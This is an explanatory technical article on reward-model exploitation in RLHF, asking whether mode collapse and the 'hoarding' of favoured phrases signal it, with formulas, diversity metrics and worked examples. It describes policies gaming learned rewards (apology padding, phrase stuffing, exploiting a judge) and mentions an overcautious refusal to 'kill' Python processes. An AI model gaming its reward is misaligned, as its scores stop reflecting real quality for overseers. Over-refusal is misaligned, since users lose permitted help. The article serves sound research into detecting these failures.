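# Hoarding and mode collapse as signs of reward-model exploitation

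## Background: learned rewards and two ways outputs become concentrated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text and are then trained further to give more useful answers. Much of this further training relies on a learned reward, which is a score given by a second model, the reward model, in place of a person. A language model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, or *reward-model exploitation*. They often mention that the outputs also became monotonous, with the same answer recurring or a favoured phrase appearing throughout. Some researchers treat this monotony as a sign of exploitation, which raises the question of whether it is a reliable one.

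### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human judgements of its answers and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

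The judgements usually take the form of comparisons, because, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, picking the better of two answers takes less effort than putting a number on one. Each record holds a prompt $x$, the answer the annotator chose, $y_c$, and the answer the annotator rejected, $y_r$. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links these numbers to the judgements:

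$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

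This procedure does not record why annotators preferred one answer to another. Any trait that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones will help to reduce the loss, and the reward model may also carry over habits from the language model it was built from. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports what looks like an example of such carry-over in ten reward models. Words that are frequent in English tended to score higher, although frequency has no obvious bearing on the quality of an answer. The association was significant in all ten models on prompts about the "best" thing, in eight on "greatest" and in seven on "worst".

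The number that comes out is the *proxy reward*. It stands in for what people want, and it is all that the optimiser sees.

### Three ways to optimise against it

The language model under optimisation is the *policy*, $\pi$: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible outputs. The model from which optimisation starts is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, measures how far the policy has moved from it:

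$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. If the reference model gives a particular answer one time in a thousand and the policy always gives it, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

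In reinforcement learning proper, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over many rounds. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

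where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to home.

Best-of-n selection draws $n$ outputs from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but it still amounts to a new policy because the outputs it keeps have a different distribution from the outputs drawn. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute this policy's divergence from the reference model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000.

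Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the reference model as the baseline. Removing the reward model does not remove the problem, because the pairs still contain whatever accidental associations the annotators left in them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods also deteriorate under heavy optimisation, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their outputs.

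KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward. They also point out that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. A large divergence is therefore not evidence that a policy is exploiting the reward model or that its outputs are monotonous.

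### When the proxy rises and quality falls

An invented example shows how a proxy can go wrong. Suppose annotators liked answers in which the assistant corrected an earlier mistake, and those answers tended to begin with an apology. The reward model trained on their judgements now adds a point for every sentence of apology, whether or not there is anything to apologise for. Users ask why their program crashes, and each answer is four sentences long. A correct explanation takes three sentences and scores 2 points, while filler scores nothing. Four sentences of apology therefore score 4, more than the 3 points for a correct explanation with one sentence of apology.

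Say the reference model gives the explanation plus filler 30% of the time, the explanation plus an apology 10% of the time, four apologies one time in a thousand, and pure filler otherwise. Best-of-n selection then works out like this:

| Outputs drawn (n) | Average proxy reward | Answers that explain the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 16 | 2.8 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 0.7% |

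The right-hand column serves as the *gold reward*, a more trusted score that is used to test the proxy but not optimised. Both scores improve up to 16 draws. By 1,000 draws, most batches include the rare answer made entirely of apologies, which gets the highest proxy score whenever it appears. The proxy therefore keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. Exploitation starts earlier and can happen while the policy is still improving. At 16 draws, the winning answer usually contains a pointless apology, and a third of its score comes from the reward model's error, yet users are much better off than with a single draw.

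Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, though the two are easily confused. Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may score just as well on new prompts as on old ones, because its ability to get high scores from the reward model generalises. It goes wrong because the reward model measures the wrong thing.

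In real training the gold reward is expensive, since the obvious candidate is a large number of fresh human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxies on those labels, so they could score any output with both the gold model and a proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same arrangement with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. One limit of this method is that the gold model is itself a learned approximation of human judgement. Human ratings are imperfect too. Casper and colleagues observe that when human approval is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate the result, the reward model and the evaluation tend to fail together.

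### Mode collapse and hoarding

*Mode collapse* is concentration across samples. A policy given the same prompt fifty times produces nearly the same output, or the same kind of output, each time. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators. Some of them learned to produce only a few of the kinds of picture in their training data.

A collapsed policy can still give good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the usual case as a small set of high-reward responses crowding out equally valid alternatives while quality remains high. This makes collapse hard to notice during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal it, because each output is fine on its own. Some collapse is desirable. Casper and colleagues imagine an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". The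 assistant does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" in nine conversations and "no" in the tenth.

Collapse also has to be defined relative to a baseline. If a policy used to get a sum wrong half the time and now always gets it right, its outputs have become more alike, but that is an improvement. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) restricts the term to a loss of variety *among correct solutions*, and counts a shift of probability from wrong answers to right ones as successful learning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the similarity of a model's outputs with that of the target texts, and by this standard some models are too varied. The measured amount of collapse will depend on which of these baselines one picks.

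*Hoarding* is concentration on a feature, in which outputs accumulate a phrase, motif, format or other trait that the proxy scores highly. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the reward reflected the "love" reactions that users attach to a chatbot's messages. Messages that had earned these reactions often ended with a warm goodbye, and the more aggressively optimised of two policies began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!". The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, against 0.72% for the baseline, and some responses repeated it over and over. Because more than 97% of responses didn't contain the word, a general measure of variety might well have shown no change.

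Sometimes the accumulation happens inside a single output. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording, using a reward metric that ignored synonyms and didn't penalize extra words. Naming more emotions improved the odds of a match, so the model produced long strings of emotion words. The reward was a hand-made formula rather than a reward model, but the mechanism is the same. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones repeated the same critique within one response. Its critique score rose while its score for the final verdict fell.

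Mode collapse and hoarding can each occur without the other. A policy that answers every request for a poem with the same sonnet has collapsed completely, even if the sonnet never repeats a phrase. Another policy might write a thousand poems on different subjects and in different forms, but mention a lantern in every one. Counting repeated phrases within each poem would miss the collapse in the first case, and comparing whole poems could easily miss the lantern in the second. The apology policy from the invented example might show either pattern, by repeating one stock paragraph of regret or by apologizing in new words each time.

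"Hoarding" is a working term, as the literature has no settled name for this behavior. The most common label is "repetition". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, tracks repeated n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. But "repetition" can also describe a policy that repeats itself across samples. "Keyword stuffing", which refers to loading web pages with search terms, fits a pattern that *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes as "inserting superficially high-reward words or phrases into otherwise incoherent text". "Feature amplification" comes closest to a general name. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use "feature-level exploitation" for policies that amplify surface traits, such as length or deference, that correlate with high scores but don't help with the task. Unlike "hoarding",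 their term includes exploitation in its definition.

A recurring phrase does not prove that a model has exploited its reward model, because the same phrase can have a different, possibly innocent, cause. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists some refusals that open with "I'm sorry" among its examples of hacking, and labels them overly cautious. Lambert discusses a similar refusal from Claude 2.1, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023. A user asked how to kill all the Python processes on a server, and the model apologised and declined to recommend "harming" them. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method for such behaviour, and points instead to the developers' guidelines for the training data and the settings in which they deployed the model.

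### The question as a table

*Concentration* will serve as the general word for mode collapse and hoarding together. A *diagnostic* is a quantity that one can compute without the gold reward and that warns when the gold reward may be falling. Since the gold reward is expensive and samples from the policy are cheap, concentration would make a very convenient diagnostic if it worked. Every stage of every training run falls somewhere in this table:

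| | Gold reward falling | Gold reward not falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs concentrated** | | |
| **Outputs not concentrated** | | |

Concentration is a good diagnostic only if the upper-right and lower-left cells are nearly empty. Runs in the upper right cause false alarms because their outputs have narrowed although nothing is wrong. Runs in the lower left go unnoticed because their outputs remain varied while quality drops.

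Concentration can appear in nearly every stage where the gold reward is falling and still be a poor warning sign, if it is almost as common in healthy stages. Suppose we save 100 stages of training, and the gold reward is falling in 30 of them. If outputs are concentrated in 28 of those 30 stages and in 62 of the 70 healthy ones, an alarm based on concentration is right 28 times out of 90, or 31% of the time. An alarm raised at random would be right 30% of the time.

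Researchers disagree about how many runs are likely to fall in the upper right cell. One view is that collapse is a symptom of exploitation. *Learning to Present* (2026), for example, attributes a slide-making agent's collapse onto a single tool to a loophole in its reward. The other view is that collapse is a separate effect of maximising any reward, sound or flawed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the training objective itself. If they are right, the upper right cell should contain many runs, because even a policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward would narrow. Neither view settles how many runs belong in the lower left cell.

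## How concentration in outputs is measured

Whether a stage of training belongs in the upper or lower row of that table depends on how one measures concentration, and the measures often conflict. Many of them use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 embedding-based measures and found that papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. For example, "remote-clique" means a sum of distances in one paper and an average in another. The measures are easier to tell apart by what they compare: the words within one output, several outputs for one prompt, outputs for different prompts, or the policy's own probabilities.

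### Repetition within one output

The simplest measure is distinct-n, which divides the number of different n-grams in a text by the total number:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}, \qquad \text{repetition-}n = 1-\text{distinct-}n$$

The text "no no no no" contains three bigrams (two-word sequences), all identical, so its distinct-2 is 1/3 and its repetition-2 is 2/3.

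Repetition-n would detect the model that wrote the same critique several times within one response. It could easily miss the model that named emotion after emotion, because a list of thirty different words contains no repetition. It also doesn't compare samples, so it misses the policy that always returns the same sonnet.

### Several outputs for one prompt

Self-BLEU extends the counting of n-grams to a set of $N$ outputs. BLEU is an older measure from machine translation. It takes the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in some reference texts, $p_n$, for lengths one to four, and combines the four shares with a penalty $B$ for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU treats each output in turn as the text and all the others as the references:

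$$\text{self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big), \qquad \text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

Identical outputs have a self-BLEU of 1. A policy can lower this score by rewording the same answer each time, so a low value is weak evidence of variety.

METEOR, another translation measure, allows for some rewording. It pairs up the words of two texts and accepts shared stems and synonyms as matches, so that "ships departed" can match "boats left". If $P$ is the matched share of one text's words and $R$ the matched share of the other's, and the $m$ matches form $c$ unbroken runs, the original version of the score is

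$$\text{METEOR}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

Averaging the METEOR score over all pairs of outputs gives a similarity for the set. METEOR works word by word, however, and two stories with the same plot but different characters and settings may have few words to match.

Embedding similarity is meant to deal with this. One embeds each output as a vector $e_i$ and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

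$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The corresponding distance, $1-\bar{s}$, is the embedding measure that researchers use most often. One weakness is that it barely registers a loss of variety when outputs are already varied. Suppose a policy's outputs fall evenly into $k$ completely dissimilar kinds. In a large sample, the average distance is about $1-1/k$, so halving the number of kinds from 32 to 16 lowers it only from 0.97 to 0.94.

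Friedman and Dieng (2022), who describe this weakness in *The Vendi Score*, propose an effective number of distinct outputs instead, following ecologists who count effective numbers of species. Put the similarity of every pair into an $N\times N$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of $K/N$. For a suitable similarity function, such as cosine similarity, these are never negative and add up to 1, so one can take their entropy as if they were proportions:

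$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all $N$ outputs are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If the outputs are completely dissimilar, every eigenvalue is $1/N$ and the score is $N$. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. The score for the policy that went from 32 kinds of output to 16 would halve. The Vendi score does not measure quality, so random strings of words may score very high. Friedman and Dieng recommend using it together with a quality metric.

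Su and colleagues tested their 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing one of three aspects of diversity at a time. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. A policy that writes stories can collapse by losing variety (dropping half its kinds of story), balance (producing one kind nine times out of ten), or disparity (making all the kinds more alike). Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three aspects, and graph entropy did best overall.

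Whether a metric measures wording or meaning matters even more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models. On story prompts, they compared the base model with a version trained to reason before it answers. A lexical measure, the number of different n-grams relative to the number expected from random draws, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The wording had become more varied while the stories had become more alike in meaning. Quality did not fall with variety, at least according to a judge model, which preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

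Measures of form and measures of meaning can also disagree in the opposite direction, so neither can replace the other. Shypula et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference tuning reduced variety of syntax but preserved variety of meaning.

When answers can be checked, one can compute any of these measures on the correct outputs alone to separate narrowing among good answers from the loss of errors. Karouzos and colleagues did this with embedding distance. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, 83% of the loss in diversity remained when they measured only correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, 38% remained, and the rest of the loss came from the disappearance of wrong answers.

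### Outputs for different prompts

Some patterns are visible only across prompts. The easiest to count is a shared opening, measured as the fraction of outputs that begin with the most common $k$-word sequence. The result depends heavily on $k$, since a policy may start every answer with the same two words and follow them with a different third word each time.

Syntactic templates are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "The harbour museum is a hidden gem" and "The village bakery was a pleasant surprise" have no bigram in common, but both follow the pattern article, noun, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun. To measure templates, researchers tag every word with its part of speech, list the sequences of a given length that recur across the collection, and report the share of outputs that contain at least one. Human writing contains templates too, so the share means little without a human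 or reference-model baseline.

Researchers can also compute an embedding distance or a Vendi score on a collection of outputs, one for each of many prompts. Much of the variety then comes from the prompts. A policy that gives one fixed answer to each of a thousand questions has collapsed on every question, but its answers will score as diverse because the questions are about different things. The measure is useful mainly for comparing two policies on the same prompts.

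### Entropy of the policy

With access to the policy's probabilities, one can measure its uncertainty directly. *Token entropy* concerns the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word, at position $t$:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

*Sequence entropy* concerns the choice of a whole output, and equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the way:

$$H(Y\mid x)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t\right]$$

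Training logs commonly show token entropy averaged over positions, which is a poor guide to how many different things a policy will write. A policy that picks one of eight unrelated plots with its first token and then writes a fixed story of 500 tokens has a sequence entropy of $\log 8$, or 2.1 nats, and an average token entropy of only 0.004. A second policy always writes the same story, also 500 tokens long, but chooses at random between two synonyms at 100 points. Its sequence entropy is 69 nats and its average token entropy is 0.14. The second policy is far more varied by both measures, although any reader would call the first more varied.

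Entropy and quality do not always change together. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports an entropy ratio of 0.73 after training on a fixed list of criteria and 0.93 after training on a changing one. On one writing benchmark, the two models scored 80.3 and 80.9, and the starting model scored 77.0. On another, the higher-entropy model beat the starting model 74% of the time, and the lower-entropy model did so 58% of the time.

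*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng) uses a base model's probabilities to measure the variety of text from any source. The base model reads the outputs one after another, and its token probabilities show how surprising each output is after the earlier ones. The method needs no embedding model. Other detectors measure the spread of a model's hidden states instead of its text or probabilities.

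### Measures suited to hoarding

For hoarding, one picks a feature $f$, such as a phrase, and counts it. If $c_f(y)$ is the number of times the feature occurs in output $y$, then

$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_f(y_i)>0],\qquad \text{mean count}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_f(y_i),\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share under }\pi}{\text{share under }\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Another measure is the ratio of mean counts, or of rates per million words. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) applied counts of this kind to 20,000 stories that four language models wrote in response to requests such as "Write a story". The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and at least one of a set of 11 words appeared in 88.3%.

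The share of stories that contain a feature and the feature's overall frequency can give different rankings. In one set of stories, the name Elias appeared in 26.5% and Mara in 16.7%, but Mara was more frequent overall, with 5,200 occurrences per million against 2,428. The ratio of a name's frequency to its baseline frequency also depends on which baseline is used. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in published fiction, but only 46 times as frequent as in the stories from one model's post-training data. Elara had a rate of 0.0 in the published fiction, so its ratio to that baseline has no usable value. Neither baseline is a reference model, so these ratios do not measure how much optimisation added to the names' frequency.

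All of these measures work only for features that someone has already thought of. One remedy is to search the whole vocabulary for words with high ratios, but among thousands of words a few will look extreme by chance, so they need to be confirmed on a fresh sample of outputs.

None of these counts involves the reward. To find out whether the proxy favours a feature, one compares its scores on $M$ pairs of outputs that match except that one has the feature, $y_i^{+}$, and the other lacks it, $y_i^{-}$:

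$$\Delta_f=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\right]$$

Evidence about creature words in deployed models' answers relies on this kind of comparison. The outputs must be matched, because those with the feature may also be better or longer. A positive $\Delta_f$ shows that the proxy rewards the feature, but people may like the feature too. Determining whether rewarding it is a mistake requires scoring the same pairs with the gold reward.

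### Five answers with two shared habits

Suppose a policy gives these five answers to someone who wants an outing for Saturday:

1. Great question! The harbour museum is a hidden gem with two old submarines.
2. Great question! Try Oakfield market, that hidden gem where farmers sell cheap cheese.
3. Great question! Cycle along Miller Lane to reach another hidden gem, Pell Bay.
4. Great question! Jazz fans should book tonight's concert at our hidden gem, Rudi's.
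5. Great question! One hidden gem, the aquarium, has its own hidden gem café.

Ignoring punctuation, each of the five answers has 13 words and therefore 12 bigrams, for a total of 60. "Great question" occurs five times, "hidden gem" occurs six times, and every other bigram occurs once, so there are 51 different bigrams.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Distinct-2, averaged over single answers | 0.98 |
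| Distinct-2, all answers together | 0.85 |
| Share with the commonest two-word opening | 100% |
| Share with the commonest three-word opening | 20% |
| Share containing "hidden gem" | 100% |
| Mean count of "hidden gem" | 1.2 |

The distinct-2 score of 0.85 gives little cause for concern, because the measure treats every bigram alike and five ordinary answers could get the same score by repeating "in the" and "it is" a few times. Feature share has already reached its maximum of 100%, so it would not change if the policy later used "hidden gem" six times in every answer, though the mean count would rise to 6. The current mean count of 1.2 is ambiguous by itself, since it could also come from one answer that uses the phrase six times and four that don't use it.

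Suppose the reference model uses the phrase in 4% of such answers, which makes the ratio 25. Suppose also that replacing "hidden gem" with "good choice" lowers the proxy reward by 0.6 points on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the proxy then predicts that people would prefer the version with the phrase 65% of the time. If people actually preferred it only half the time, the phrase would be rewarded because of an error in the proxy, which the table could not have shown.

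### Length, temperature, sample size and embedding model

Output length affects measures of concentration. If a policy uses a word once per thousand words on average, the word will appear in about 10% of outputs that are 100 words long and in 63% of outputs that are 1,000 words long. An apparent sixfold increase in hoarding may therefore come entirely from longer outputs, which can be checked by measuring the word's rate per thousand words. Longer texts also tend to have a lower distinct-n because they reuse common n-grams. *Diverse, not Short* reports that common diversity metrics systematically favour shorter outputs, and that reward models used for preference optimisation do too.

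Temperature, $T$, is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the policy's choices by making each token's probability proportional to $\pi(v)^{1/T}$. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%. Comparing one policy at 1.0 with another at 0.6 would confuse the effect of temperature with the effect of training. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model was 1.0.

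The number of samples affects most set-level measures. With more outputs, each one has more references to overlap with, which tends to raise self-BLEU, and common phrases recur, which lowers pooled distinct-n. The Vendi score can never exceed the number of outputs, so ten samples from a policy with fifty equally likely, completely different answers can score at most ten. Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) computed a variant of the Vendi score for 73 website designs and got 12.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 to 15.0. The usual bootstrap, which resamples items with replacement, would have biased the result downwards because it creates duplicates.

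Any measure computed from embeddings depends on how the embedding model measures similarity. For the five earlier answers about Saturday, a model that responds mostly to tone might give every pair a similarity of 0.8, for a Vendi score of 1.9. One that responds mostly to subject might give every pair 0.3, for a score of 4.3. Only the first score suggests collapse, although the text is the same.

### Why scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal collapse

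Quality evaluations usually score each output by itself and take the average, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s(x,y_i)$. If a policy writes a hundred different stories that each score 7, then switches to writing one of them a hundred times, every score and the average stay at 7. A better judge would not help, because the change is visible only when outputs are compared with one another. The same is true of the gold reward and of human raters who read one story each.

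A reader can notice hoarding in a single answer when a phrase occurs eight times in it, but a phrase that occurs once in every answer looks normal each time.

*Evaluation Blindness* describes a case from work by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The paper distinguishes failures that no available signal could detect from those that go unnoticed because nobody installed the right monitor. Collapse is the second kind, since two samples are enough to start comparing outputs. In *RISE-RL* (2026), a judge compares two sets of stories on features such as openings, narrative viewpoint and imagery, and rates which set is more diverse on a scale from −3 to +3.

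### Variety of wording and variety of substance

Some training methods reward variety to prevent collapse. For example, *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives weight to deviation, which is how much a training example differs from the others for the same prompt. Researchers judge such methods mostly by lexical and embedding measures.

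*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines two less superficial features of stories: the emotional arc, or how feeling rises and falls over the story, and the type of opening. Both collapsed even in a model trained with diversity-preserving techniques. The paper tentatively attributes this to hacking of preference signals implicit in the data, which training then amplifies. The collapse alone would not prove that, because the same narrowing would follow if readers really preferred one kind of arc.

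Story arcs are harder to compare than phrases. To compare them, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scores every sentence of a story for emotional arousal, smooths the scores into a curve, and measures how far the curves of different stories diverge. It also compares where the turning points fall.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in ordinary post-training. They cut human stories off at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them, five times each. They then measured how far the topic moved from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these steps by their mean. A high value means that the topic moves little in some places and a lot in others. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the human continuations averaged 0.105, the base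 model 0.096 and the first post-trained version 0.089. The last version was about 22% below the human value. Surprise, curiosity and conflict also became rarer, and neutral sentences became more common. The base model was already flatter than the human writers, so post-training accounts for only part of the gap.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether diversity-preserving methods produce correct solutions to a math problem that use different approaches, such as algebra and geometry. On 80 pairs of solutions, two human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, and a judge model agreed with the final human labels 85% of the time. Bigram and embedding distances were unreliable. After light rewording, two solutions with the same approach came out farther apart than two with different approaches.

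Lee and colleagues then used the judge to count the distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions. They compared two base models with versions trained by GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and by three methods that also reward variety:

| Training | Approaches, 3-billion model | Approaches, 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Rewarding embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.51 |
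| Rewarding textual diversity | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Rewarding different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

With the larger model, all three methods left fewer approaches than plain GRPO, even though they preserved the kinds of variety they rewarded. With the smaller model, two of the three did slightly better than GRPO but remained well below the base model. The count includes only correct solutions, so the decline can't be explained by wrong answers disappearing.

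Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's assessment of variety as a reward. The policy learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

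## Theory: why maximising a score concentrates outputs

Measurements can establish that a policy has narrowed, but not whether the cause is an error in the reward model or maximisation itself.

### Maximising expected reward alone

Fix one prompt, and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ for its score. The expected reward is a weighted average of the scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

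A policy's expected score is a weighted average of the scores of its outputs, so no policy can beat one that always gives the top-scoring output. If only one output has the top score, this policy is the only optimum, because any chance of a different output lowers the average. For example, if a thousand good stories score 7.00 and one scores 7.01, the optimal policy produces that one story every time. This holds wherever the scores come from, even if they measure quality perfectly.

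Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that if several outputs share the top score, giving only one of them is still optimal. Any other way of dividing the probability among them is optimal too. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as flat over an infinite set of policies, from one answer repeated forever to the full variety of top-scoring answers. A policy can therefore maximise expected reward with or without collapsing, and the outcome depends on where training starts and how it updates the policy.

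### The optimum under a KL penalty

Call the objective with the usual penalty $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To find the best policy, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

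Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Now substitute this for $r(y)$ in $J$. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The derivation is valid only if $Z$ is finite, which holds whenever the rewards have an upper limit.

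Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman's companion paper, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), credits Ziebart with deriving the same form for reinforcement learning in 2010, for the special case of a uniform reference model. A KL penalty towards a uniform distribution is equivalent to an entropy bonus, so the formula covers that case too. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. On that view, training moves the policy towards a fixed target determined by the reward, the reference model and $\beta$.

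Comparing two outputs makes the formula easier to use, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The difference in reward between two outputs multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this to show that a proxy can be wrong about every output and still do no harm, as long as it is wrong by the same amount each time.

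### Two equally good answers

Suppose someone asks how to remove a coffee stain, and vinegar and baking soda work equally well. The reference model recommends vinegar 60% of the time and baking soda 40%. The reward model scores the vinegar answer 0.1 points higher because of an accident in its training data. With $\beta=0.02$, optimisation multiplies the odds of vinegar by $e^{0.1/0.02}=e^5$, or about 148. This raises the odds from 1.5 to 223, so the policy now recommends vinegar 99.6% of the time. The gold reward hasn't changed, since either answer removes the stain.

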